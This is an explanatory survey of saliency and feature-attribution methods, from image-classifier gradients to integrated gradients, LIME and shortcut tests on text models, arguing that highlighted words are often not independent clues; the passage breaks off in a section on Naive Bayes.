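# Saliency attribution from image classifiers to text, and why words are not independent clues

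## Feature attribution and its start in image classifiers

Feature attribution scores each part of a model's input, such as a pixel in a photograph or a word in a sentence, by how much it contributes to the model's output. The scores are usually shown as a heatmap, with the strongest colour on the highest-scoring parts. Researchers developed the main methods on image classifiers, networks that sort photographs into classes such as "dog" or "car", and began applying them to text around 2014. A heatmap that marks three words in a sentence doesn't show whether those words are three separate reasons for the output.

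*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives an example from automated fact-checking in which words are not independent clues. A model receives a claim and a piece of evidence and predicts whether the evidence supports the claim. The three words with the highest scores could be "Rodney", "California" and "USA", which is confusing as an explanation because none of these words supports or refutes anything by itself. The support comes from matches between the two texts, which a single score per word cannot represent. "Rodney King riots" appears in both texts, and "the most populous county in the USA" in one matches "Los Angeles County" in the other.

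Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras (2021) write in *Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction* that the clues in text classification are typically separate words or phrases, which readers can often consider independently of the rest of the text. They reject that assumption for judging translations, because identifying a word as a translation error requires considering the words around it. Testing the claim requires explaining what the attribution methods compute and defining "separate" strictly enough to check against a model.

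### Basic concepts

The *model score* is the single number that an attribution explains. A classifier with a thousand classes outputs a thousand numbers for each photograph, and the user picks one to explain, such as the number for "dog". In a model that predicts translation quality, the score is the predicted quality. A *feature* is any part of the input that receives its own attribution, such as a pixel, a square patch, or a word.

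The *gradient* of the score is a list with one entry per feature. Each entry is the rate at which the score changes when that feature changes by a tiny amount and all the others stay as they are. In the notation of a lecture by Covert and Lee (2022), in *Propagation-based explanations*, the entry for feature i is the limit of

[f(x + ε eᵢ) − f(x)] / ε

as ε shrinks to zero, where f is the model score, x the input, and eᵢ a step in feature i alone. Neural networks learn from gradients anyway. The standard procedure, backpropagation, works backward through the layers to find how the prediction error would change with each of the network's internal weights. For attribution one continues the same procedure down to the input, and puts the model score in place of the error.

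A language model takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model first converts each token into a vector, its *embedding*, which depends on the token and its position but not on the neighbouring words. A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer, each position takes in information from the other positions, in proportions called *attention* weights, which the model computes afresh for each text. The vector at a token's position after one or more layers is called a *hidden state*.

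The word "good" has the same embedding in "very good" and "not good", but its hidden state in a later layer can differ between the two, so a score for that hidden state is not a score for the word "good" alone. Fomicheva and colleagues say one reason it is especially hard to extract explanations from such models is that a word's vector can contain information about its interactions with other words as well as its identity.

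An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and *plausible* if it convinces people. People easily confuse the two. The wording follows Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who call this confusion dangerous in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. In their example, a second program learns from human-written explanations to justify the first model's decision in words. The justification may sound right, but nothing guarantees that it matches what the first model computed. A heatmap is plausible if it marks the words a person would have marked, which is easy to check. Faithfulness is harder to check because, as Sun points out, nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests that rest on different assumptions.

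### Gradients as the importance of pixels

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of one photograph by their influence on one class score. They began with a case where the ranking is obvious. Suppose the score for class c is linear:

S_c(I) = w_c · I + b_c

Here I is the photograph written as a list of pixel values, w_c is a list of weights, one for each pixel value, and b_c is a constant. Raising a pixel by one unit changes the score by that pixel's weight, whatever values the other pixels have. The size of each weight therefore fully describes that pixel's importance.

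A deep network is far from linear, so it has no such list of weights. But any smooth function looks linear from close enough, in the way that a curve looks like its tangent. Simonyan and colleagues therefore replaced the network, in the neighbourhood of the one photograph I₀, by its first-order Taylor expansion:

S_c(I) ≈ w · I + b, with w = ∂S_c/∂I at I = I₀

The weights w are now the gradient of the class score at that photograph. A different photograph gives different weights. A colour image has three values per pixel, one each for red, green and blue, and so three derivatives. To get one number per pixel, the authors took the largest in absolute size:

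M(i, j) = max over colour channels k of |w(i, j, k)|

The grid M is the *saliency map*. Computing it takes a single backward pass through the network and no training data beyond the class labels the network learned from. Each published map is an average over ten cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph. The absolute value removes the sign, so a pixel gets the same value whether brightening it would raise the "dog" score or lower it by the same amount.

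Simonyan and colleagues tested the maps in the 2013 ImageNet challenge, on a task where a program has to name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it. They computed a saliency map for each of the network's five best guesses. They took the top 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the bottom 30% as samples of the background's, then used a standard algorithm to divide the photograph into foreground and background by colour. They drew the box around the largest connected piece of foreground. The method used no box labels and had a top-5 error of 46.4%. The winning system, which had learned from box labels, had an error of 29.9%. Simonyan and colleagues' own entry from the year before, which had also learned from box labels, had an error of 50.0% on the same data.

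So the gradient lands on the object often enough to be useful, but this is weaker evidence that it explains the network's answer than it looks. Some of the credit for the boxes belongs to the colour step, which was added because the map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object. A box also records where a person sees the object, so the test measures how plausible the map looks to people. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which their own method also marks pixels on the leaf. A score based on boxes would count those pixels as a mistake, though the leaf may well have helped the network reach its answer.

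Researchers used gradients to explain single decisions before there were deep image classifiers, and Simonyan and colleagues credit this earlier work. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) explained a prediction by the gradient of the class probability at that input, keeping the sign of each component. For classifiers that output only a label, they fitted a second, smooth classifier to imitate the first and used its gradient instead. On a classic set of flower measurements, their explanations showed that one species differs from *Iris versicolor* in having smaller petals and another in having larger ones, whereas ranking features over the whole data set would show only that petals matter.

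Their simplest illustration has two features and a class that fills a right-angled triangle. The prediction depends almost entirely on one feature near two of the edges, but on both features along the slanted edge and at the corners. How much a feature matters therefore varies with the values of both features. A gradient at one point cannot show this variation because it gives only one number per feature, for that point alone.

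The first-order approximation behind a saliency map drops the next terms of the Taylor expansion, which multiply the change in one pixel by the change in another and weight each product by a second derivative. That pixels act separately under small changes is therefore assumed rather than shown. The approximation offers no guarantee for large changes, such as removing the dog's head. Covert and Lee similarly note in their lecture that a gradient measures sensitivity to a small change, which may have little to do with what happens when a feature disappears.

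### Occlusion

One can also just remove the feature and see. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether a classifier responds to the object in a photograph or to its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the photograph and recorded, for each position, the probability that the network gave to the correct class. This is *occlusion*, and the score of a part i is the drop

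f(x) − f(x without i)

In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when a square covered the dog's face. With the face covered and the ball in view, the network's top label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the group of units with the strongest response in a late layer responded to lettering on the car, while the output depended most on the wheel. A strong response inside the network is therefore poor evidence of what the output depends on.

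Occlusion requires only running the model, without computing gradients, and it directly measures the effect of a large change to the image. It takes one run for each position of the square, and the experimenter must decide what counts as "removed", since a grey square is still input to the model. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that in all such tests the score may drop simply because the damaged image is unlike anything in the training data.

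Class probabilities have to sum to one, so the probability of "Pomeranian" can fall because the dog's score went down or because the ball's score went up. Simonyan and colleagues had met the same problem when they generated images to maximise a class, and they used the raw class score because lowering the other classes' scores is enough to raise a probability. Even with raw scores, occlusion measures the effect of a part while everything else is in place, so covering only the dog's nose doesn't show whether the nose would matter as much in a picture without the ears.

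For a linear score, multiplying the gradient by the input gives the same result as occlusion, because setting feature i to zero lowers the score by exactly wᵢxᵢ. For other models, as Covert and Lee explain, the product approximates that change, and its accuracy depends on how closely the tangent at the input matches the model's score when the feature is set to zero.

### Integrated gradients

The tangent can be very bad. Sundararajan and colleagues give a model with one feature:

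f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A model with one feature, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient-based attribution would give the feature no importance, even though moving it from 0 to 2 produced the entire output. Real networks flatten out in the same way when the evidence for a class is overwhelming, so a little more or less of it makes no difference.

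Their remedy is to collect gradients along the way. One first chooses a *baseline input* x′, meant to stand for the absence of any signal. One then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x, averages the gradient over the whole line, and multiplies by the distance that each feature has travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model score, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example with x′ = 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. Multiplying the average gradient, 1/2, by the distance, 2, gives the feature a score of 1, which is the full change in output.

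For any model that is differentiable almost everywhere, the scores of *integrated gradients* sum to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. This property is called completeness. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up a function's slopes along a path gives its total change. In practice, the integral is replaced by a sum over 20 to 300 points, which is usually accurate to within 5%. Comparing the total of the scores with F(x) − F(x′) shows whether the points were close enough together.

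For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image as the baseline. It contains no objects, and the network's score for any class on it is close to zero, so the attributions divide up nearly the whole output. Because the formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, a black pixel in the photograph always gets an attribution of zero, even if the network relies on it. They note that an image of random noise would also contain no objects, but prefer black partly because it produces cleaner pictures of the attributions.

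*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses a two-feature example to show how much the baseline matters. The score is x₁ × x₂, and both features equal 1. From the baseline (0, 0), both features rise together and the gradient for each equals the current value of the other, so each gets 1/2. From the baseline (1, 0), the first feature does not change, so it gets 0 and the second gets 1. The model and its prediction are the same in both cases. Sarpong and Commey see no error in either answer, because each divides up the difference from a different baseline, and they conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions like the choice of baseline.

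The straight line is also a choice. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line. Another method is to switch the features from baseline to actual value one at a time and average over the two possible orders, which gives each feature 1/2. This is the idea behind the Shapley value from game theory. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective". They object more firmly to the amount of computation the second method needs, since an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and following even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network.

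Even when scores satisfy completeness, a feature's score may not measure what that feature contributed by itself. In the product example with a baseline of (0, 0), each feature is credited with half the output, yet neither alone would have produced anything. Something similar happens in real images. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, the rims of lesions received positive scores and the interiors negative ones. They took this to mean that the network focuses on the boundary, which is a contrast between neighbouring pixels rather than a property of any single pixel. They say in their conclusion that they have not addressed interactions between input features.

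### Interactions and independent clues

A feature interaction, in the words of Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, is a situation where the effect of one feature "depends on the state of a second feature". Their examples are the words "not" and "good" in a film review, and the ears, nose and eyes that together support the label "dog". To measure an interaction between two features one needs the model score in four cases, with the rest of the input unchanged:

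interaction = f(both) − f(first) − f(second) + f(neither)

Here f(first) is the score with the first feature present and the second absent, and so on. The formula takes the effect of adding the first feature when the second is present, f(both) − f(second), and subtracts the effect of adding it when the second is absent, f(first) − f(neither). If the two effects are equal, the result is zero. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) use this formula in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* and give the same reason for the zero.

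The first two rows below use invented scores for how favourable a film review is; the third is the product from above.

| Features | f(neither) | f(first) | f(second) | f(both) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dull", "slow" | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| "not", "good" | 0 | −0.5 | 2 | −2 | −3.5 |
| x₁ and x₂ in x₁ × x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

"Dull" lowers the review's score by one point whether or not "slow" is there. "Good" raises the score by two points alone but lowers it by 1.5 after "not". The difference between these two effects is the interaction, −3.5.

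*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) pictures the four cases as the corners of a rectangle, with the model score as the height above each corner. If all four points lie on a plane, the score is a sum of one function of the first feature and one of the second, and the interaction is zero. Otherwise, the interaction measures how far one point lies above or below the plane through the other three. As the rectangle shrinks, the four-term difference divided by the lengths of both sides approaches the mixed second derivative, which is the weight on the products that the first-order Taylor expansion dropped. This derivative is little help for ReLU networks, because they consist of flat pieces and their second derivatives vanish almost everywhere. The four-case version still works because it compares points that lie far apart.

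Statisticians have long known the design, which tests every combination of the factors under study. Tsang, Enouen and Liu trace it to field trials that began in 1843 at the Rothamsted agricultural station in England. In the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher stressed that only such trials give information about interactions. Many researchers had preferred to vary one factor at a time, as occlusion does.

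If the second "feature" is everything in the input except part i, it follows from the definition that the occlusion score of i equals the effect of i on its own plus the interaction between i and all the rest. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) separates these two terms for single predictions. It also measures pairs of features, with all other features at their actual values. The pair measure is zero when the model has no term that couples the two features.

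Whether two clues interact, and how strongly, depends on what the analyst counts as "absent" (the baseline) and on the scale of the score. Suppose the score is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and "present" means 1. If "absent" means 0, the four scores are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the interaction is zero. If "absent" means −1, they are 0, 0, 0 and 2, and the interaction is 2. To see the effect of scale, suppose two clues each add 2 to a raw score that starts at 0, with no interaction. Converting the four scores to probabilities with the usual S-shaped curve gives about 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98. The interaction is now −0.28, because a probability cannot rise above 1. Anyone who claims that clues are or aren't separate therefore has to specify the score and the baseline.

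Features are *independent clues* when no pair of them interacts, whatever else the input contains. In the product x₁ × x₂ × x₃, for example, the first two features interact only when the third is present. Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical as inputs grow, since the words of a 40-word sentence have more than a trillion subsets. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu check each pair in only two settings, with the rest of the input unchanged and with the rest at the baseline. Independence in this sense does not depend on how often words occur together. "Dull" and "slow" may often appear in the same reviews and still be independent clues for a model that adds up their effects.

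When clues are independent, the score for the whole input is the score for the empty input plus one fixed amount per feature. Occlusion finds that amount regardless of which other features are present. Integrated gradients finds it too, if the effects also add up for the partly faded inputs along its path. A reader can then treat three marked words as three separate reasons. The simplest example is the linear score that Simonyan and colleagues started with. BagNets, a family of deep image classifiers, come close to this by design because they add up evidence from small patches.

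## Carrying saliency from pixels to words

People who look at a saliency map of a photograph see the shape that the marked pixels form, because a single pixel means nothing to them. Words have meaning individually, so people who see a heatmap over a sentence easily take each marked word for a separate reason. The mathematics moved from photographs to text almost unchanged. The difficulties arose because a network represents a word as a vector with up to several hundred entries, and there is no obvious choice of vector to represent the word's absence.

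### Saliency maps for film reviews

*Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network* (Denil, Demiraj and colleagues, 2014) applied the gradient method of Simonyan and colleagues to film reviews. The model has two stages, both convolutional networks like those that classify photographs. The first slides small filters along the word embeddings of a sentence to produce one vector for the sentence. The second does the same with the sentence vectors to produce one vector for the review, which the model uses to predict whether the review is positive or negative. Because each sentence has its own vector, the gradient method can score whole sentences as well as words.

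Denil and colleagues differentiated the loss, which measures how far a prediction is from the correct label, instead of the class score that Simonyan and colleagues had used. They ran the network on a review and computed the loss against the opposite of its prediction, so a review classified as positive got the label "negative". They chose this false label, the *pseudo-label*, because it produces the greatest loss. If the label were the network's own confident answer, the loss would be almost zero and almost flat, and the gradients would be tiny. With only two classes, the choice of label affects the size of the gradients but not their ranking within a review, because both losses depend on the same difference between the two class scores.

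Nobody can raise a word by a small amount, so the authors pictured each position in the text as a row of switches, one for every word in the dictionary. The switch for the actual word is at 1 and all the others are at 0. The derivative of the loss with respect to the switch that is on comes out as a dot product,

wᵢ = δᵢ · eᵢ

where eᵢ is the word's embedding and δᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding. The absolute value of wᵢ is the word's saliency. The score for a sentence uses the same formula, with the sentence vector in place of eᵢ.

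To test the sentence scores without paying people to mark sentences, the authors trained a second, simple classifier (naive Bayes) on full reviews and then gave it only the highest-scoring sentences. *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014), a later version of the work, reports 83.0% accuracy on full reviews and 82.8% on extracts containing at most a fifth of the sentences. Random extracts of the same length gave 73.2%. The first and last sentences together gave only 68.6%, because many reviews open with the plot or with where the reviewer saw the film.

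The extracts clearly preserve the reviewer's opinion, but the test doesn't show whether the network itself relied on those sentences, because a different classifier, Naive Bayes, judged them. Naive Bayes also treats each word as separate evidence and adds the evidence up, so the test favours sentences whose words are informative individually.

### "I hate the movie"

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, took the derivative with respect to every dimension of every word's embedding. They plotted the absolute values in a grid with one row per word and one column for each of the 60 dimensions. They compared three sentiment classifiers that read a sentence word by word and carry a vector from each word to the next: a simple recurrent network; an LSTM, which has gates that control how much of the vector to keep; and a pair of LSTMs that read the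 sentence in opposite directions.

For "I hate the movie", all three maps were strongest at "hate". For "I hate the movie that I saw last night", "hate" still stood out, although the simple network's map also marked words unrelated to the opinion. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simple network's map marked only the second clause, yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative. It classified "though the plot is interesting" alone as positive with high confidence, so it must have relied on "I hate the movie" to classify the full sentence, even though its map didn't mark those words.

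Li and colleagues concluded that first derivatives don't capture everything one would want to see, perhaps because they only roughly approximate each word's contribution and may not work in highly non-linear cases. A likely explanation is that "hate" had already pushed the score to a level where it hardly changes, as in the one-feature example of Sundararajan and colleagues. The sentence shows that a word can decide the answer and still have almost no gradient. It does not show that the two clauses interact, since a strong negative clue and a weaker positive one would also add up to a negative verdict.

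### One number per word

A colour pixel has three derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest. An embedding can have hundreds, and researchers have reduced them to one score in several ways. Some take the L2 norm, which is the length of the gradient vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Some average or add the entries, keeping their signs. Others follow Denil and colleagues and take the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, a method called gradient times input. An invented example with three dimensions shows how much the choice of method can affect the score.

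| | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, −2, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Embedding | (1, 1, 1) | (−2, −1, 3) |
| L2 norm of the gradient | 3 | 1.4 |
| Sum of the gradient's entries | 1 | 2 |
| Dot product with the embedding | 1 | −3 |

A matters about twice as much as B when measured by the norm, but half as much when measured by the sum. The dot product counts A as evidence for the class and B as stronger evidence against it.

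The norm is the fastest rate at which the score can change when the embedding moves in any direction, so it is never negative and doesn't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. The dot product estimates how far the score would fall if a zero vector replaced the embedding. The sum is hard to defend because it gives the rate of change when all entries rise equally, and that direction has no meaning in an embedding. Rotating all the embeddings and adjusting the next layer to compensate would leave the model's outputs, the norm, and the dot product unchanged, but it would change the sum.

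Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, compared the norm with gradient times input on four transformer classifiers. They blanked out words from the top of each ranking until the predicted class changed. In most cases the class changed after far fewer words with the norm's ranking, although the norm ignores the sign.

### Baseline inputs for text

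Integrated gradients needs a baseline input with as many positions as the text, and text has no equivalent of a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend filling every position with the zero vector. No word has that embedding, so the baseline isn't a valid input, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so the zero vector can stand for a completely unimportant word. But *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) reports that integrated gradients showed no recognisable pattern on a question-answering example, attributes this to the zero baseline, and calls the choice of a better one an open issue.

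The main alternatives are two special tokens, the padding token and the mask token. Programs add padding tokens to short texts to make all texts the same length. The mask token belongs to BERT and its relatives, transformers that learn language by guessing words hidden behind it. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues that the padding vector could happen to lie close to a real word, whereas training has ideally put the mask vector about equally far from all words. He hid the 20% of words with the highest scores and measured how far the predicted probability fell. For integrated gradients on film reviews, replacing padding with the mask token increased the fall from 0.12 to 0.30 for BERT and from 0.19 to 0.53 for DistilBERT, a smaller version.

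The model should also give a good baseline a score near zero, as it does a black image. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports a score of 0.07 for a text of 100 mask tokens and 1.12 for 100 padding tokens. For a single token, the scores were 1.36 and 1.40, so the mask token's advantage disappears in very short texts. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) adds the average of all embeddings as a fourth candidate.

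Enguehard's own method also moves one word at a time from the mask token to its actual embedding, leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. He does this because all words fade in together on the straight path of integrated gradients, and the half-faded sentences along the way may mean something quite different from the original. By completeness, each word's total then equals the model score of the sentence minus the score with that word masked. This is the word's occlusion score, which two runs of the model would give without any gradients. It does better than ordinary integrated gradients on most of his tests, so the gradients seem to have added little there.

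The language models behind chatbots mostly lack a mask token, because they learn by predicting the next token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that such models have never learned to treat zero vectors or padding as missing information. The paper's own model trains with a mask token, so it has a usable baseline. Users of other models can replace a word with another real word. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), which describes a software library for attribution, advises replacements that fit the context, such as "Sarah" for "Dave" or "Seattle" for "Palm Coast". The score then measures the effect of "Dave" compared with "Sarah", which is narrower than the effect of the name overall.

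### Deleting words

Occlusion can also be done by deleting a word without replacing it and running the model on the remaining words, which often don't form a sentence. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word, the one whose removal would lower the model's confidence the least, as long as the model's answer stayed the same. If the importance scores are right, the words left at the end should be the ones that matter.

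In one case the model read a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When the procedure cut the question down to "did", the model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Questions about paragraphs and questions about photographs both shrank to an average of 2.3 words. People could no longer answer most of them, and their score on the paragraph questions fell from 81 to 32 out of 100. When the authors showed people a reduced question next to one with randomly deleted words, people chose each almost equally often.

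Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, since training never taught the models to be unsure about nonsense. In the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", "Broncos" was removed first, although the paragraph names two teams and so the question can't be answered without it. The low score for "Broncos" is then accurate, and the fault is in the model. When they trained the models further to be unsure about reduced inputs, the questions about paragraphs stopped shrinking at an average of 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on unreduced questions.

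Better confidence estimates would not fix every problem the authors found. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, deleting one supposedly unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. When removing one word changes another word's occlusion score, the two words interact by definition. The authors write that a heatmap suggests a weighted combination of words, as in a linear model, which is misleading when the model combines words in other ways.

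Deletion also misleads when clues are redundant. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) consider a model that answers "yes" if either of two features is present. When both are present, removing one doesn't change the answer, so the first one removed looks irrelevant. Film reviews often repeat their praise, and Zafar and colleagues suspect that this redundancy is one reason attributions for text are unstable.

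### LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, delete many words at once. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), makes thousands of copies of a text, each with a random set of words missing, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits a linear model to the results:

g(z′) = w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + … + w_d z′_d

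Here z′ᵢ is 1 if word i is present in the copy and 0 if it is missing. The fit minimises the squared difference between g and the classifier's output, and copies that resemble the original text count for more. To keep the explanation readable, LIME limits how many words can have nonzero weights. These weights are the attributions. LIME needs no access to the model's internals.

The LIME paper describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Single-word scores are what the user needs here, because the fault lies in single words.

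The formula for g has no term for two words together, so LIME assumes from the start that words are independent clues. The invented scores for "not" and "good" were 0 with neither word, −0.5 with "not" alone, 2 with "good" alone and −2 with both. If all four copies count equally and the linear model may include a constant, the best fit gives "not" a weight of −2.25 and "good" a weight of +0.25. It misses each of the four scores by 0.875, a quarter of the interaction. A reader would see "good" as slightly favourable, although adding it after "not" lowers the score by 1.5. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even close to the text being explained. They add that the fit's error is easy to measure and could be shown to the user with the weights.

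Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the model's score back through the network. Each unit divides its share among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions to its value, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, brought the method from images to text and added up the shares of a word's embedding dimensions to get one signed score. They tested it on a network that sorts newsgroup messages by topic, deleting words by setting their vectors to zero. Deleting the highest-scoring words hurt correct classifications more than deleting the words with the largest gradient norms. Deleting the words with the most negative scores corrected some wrong classifications. Deleting words with small gradient norms did not help, because a small norm means that a word is irrelevant rather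 than evidence against the class.

Sarpong and Commey note that in ReLU networks without constant terms, a common version of relevance propagation gives the same scores as gradient times input. It may therefore outperform the gradient norm partly because it keeps the sign and multiplies by the embedding, which suits a test that sets embeddings to zero.

### Tests with planted shortcuts

These methods often contradict each other. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares their scores for one BERT classifier on one film review. The gradient norm gives "eastwood" the highest score of all the words, gradient times input and LIME give it the lowest, and integrated gradients gives it a middling one. Finding out which method to believe requires a model whose reasons for its predictions are already known.

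The authors produced such models by planting shortcuts. They copied some texts from a data set, inserted artificial tokens, and set the label by a rule about those tokens. In the simplest rule, a single token decides the label. In the second, that token counts only if another special token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens that occur together decides the label. A model trained on a mixture of original and altered texts got nearly 100% of new planted examples right, while a model trained only on the original texts got 50%, no better than guessing. The first model must therefore be using the planted tokens, so a faithful method should rank them at the top.

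The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top in short film reviews (first for a single token, in the top two for a pair).

| Method | BERT: single | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered | LSTM: single | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
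| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

On BERT, the same gradients are almost perfect when reduced by the norm and poor when averaged. Gradient times input does well on the LSTM and badly on BERT. A mask baseline raises integrated gradients on BERT to 0.71 on the single token, still well below the plain norm. LIME is the steadiest method, but it drops from 0.98 to 0.77 on BERT when the rule involves order. All these figures come from one training run per model, so small differences mean little, but the large ones show that a method that does well on one model may do badly on another.

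Performance on a single token is also a poor guide to performance on pairs. For the LSTM, the gradient norm finds a single token 95% of the time, but on pairs it finds one of the two on average. Even a heatmap that scores perfectly on the ordered pair shows only that both tokens stand out. It does not show that each token predicts nothing alone or that their order decides the label. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that such scores do not reveal interactions.

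Zafar and colleagues found that even a single method can highlight different words for two very similar classifiers. They trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting values of their last layers and gave the same answer to nearly every text. For texts on which the two agreed, they compared the quarter of words ranked highest for each classifier. With integrated gradients, an average of 56% of the words in either list appeared in both, compared with 50% when the second classifier's last layers were untrained. With plain gradients the two figures were 68% and 69%, so much of what these heatmaps show must come from the pretrained part of the network or from the text itself.

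### Newer language models

Later work has examined how a planted word affects a model internally. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on film reviews in which one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. The names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews. Adding the "bad" actor's name to positive reviews lowered the model's accuracy on them from 84% to 54%. They traced the effect to a few attention heads, the components that compute attention weights, in the late layers. These heads detect the name and push the output towards a label regardless of the rest of the review. A shortcut like this is close to an independent clue, so a score for the name alone describes it well.

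With current models, the practical problem is often access, because many return only text, and that text varies from one run to the next. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) swap a token for its nearest neighbours in an embedding space, collect many answers to each version, and check whether the answers differ more than chance would explain. In one example, a model's legal advice depended on a person's name that should have been irrelevant. They give illustrations of this kind but do not compare their results with a known right answer.

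Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid both deletion and a fixed baseline. Their score for a prompt token is

log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown) ]

The lower probability is an average over every token possible in that position, each weighted by the probability the model assigns it given the rest of the prompt. The replacements therefore mostly make sense, which removes the problem of nonsense inputs. But words can still carry each other's information. If the other words make a token nearly certain, as "New" often does for "York", almost all the weight in the average falls on the original prompt, and the token's score cannot rise much above zero even if the response depends heavily on it.

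Attribution methods also still handle missing words poorly. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) scored internal features of GPT-2 instead of words, using pairs of texts that differ by a known change. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a random feature that should score high ranks above a random one that should not. The AUC was 0.79 when the change inserted an expression of sentiment, but 0.52, barely better than guessing, when the change deleted one. A translation that leaves out a word of the original has a deletion error of this kind.

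## When clues can be counted separately

Researchers built text classifiers that treated words as independent clues long before they applied saliency heatmaps to text, and those classifiers were hard to beat. They did well partly because single words often reveal the answer in the tasks they were used for, and partly because a classifier can pick the right class even if it models how the words combine incorrectly.

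### Naive Bayes

Naive Bayes, which Maron invented in 1961 to sort documents by subject, decides by adding up the evidence of single words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, describe its two simplifications. The first is to treat a text as a "bag of words" and ignore positions, so that "love" has the same effect as the first word of a review or the last. The second is to assume that, within a class c, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words:

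P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ | c) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c) × … × P(wₙ | c)

Bayes' rule then gives the odds that a review is positive (+) rather than negative (−):

P(+ | text) / P(− | text) = P(+) / P(−) × the product over all words of P(wᵢ | +) / P(wᵢ | −)

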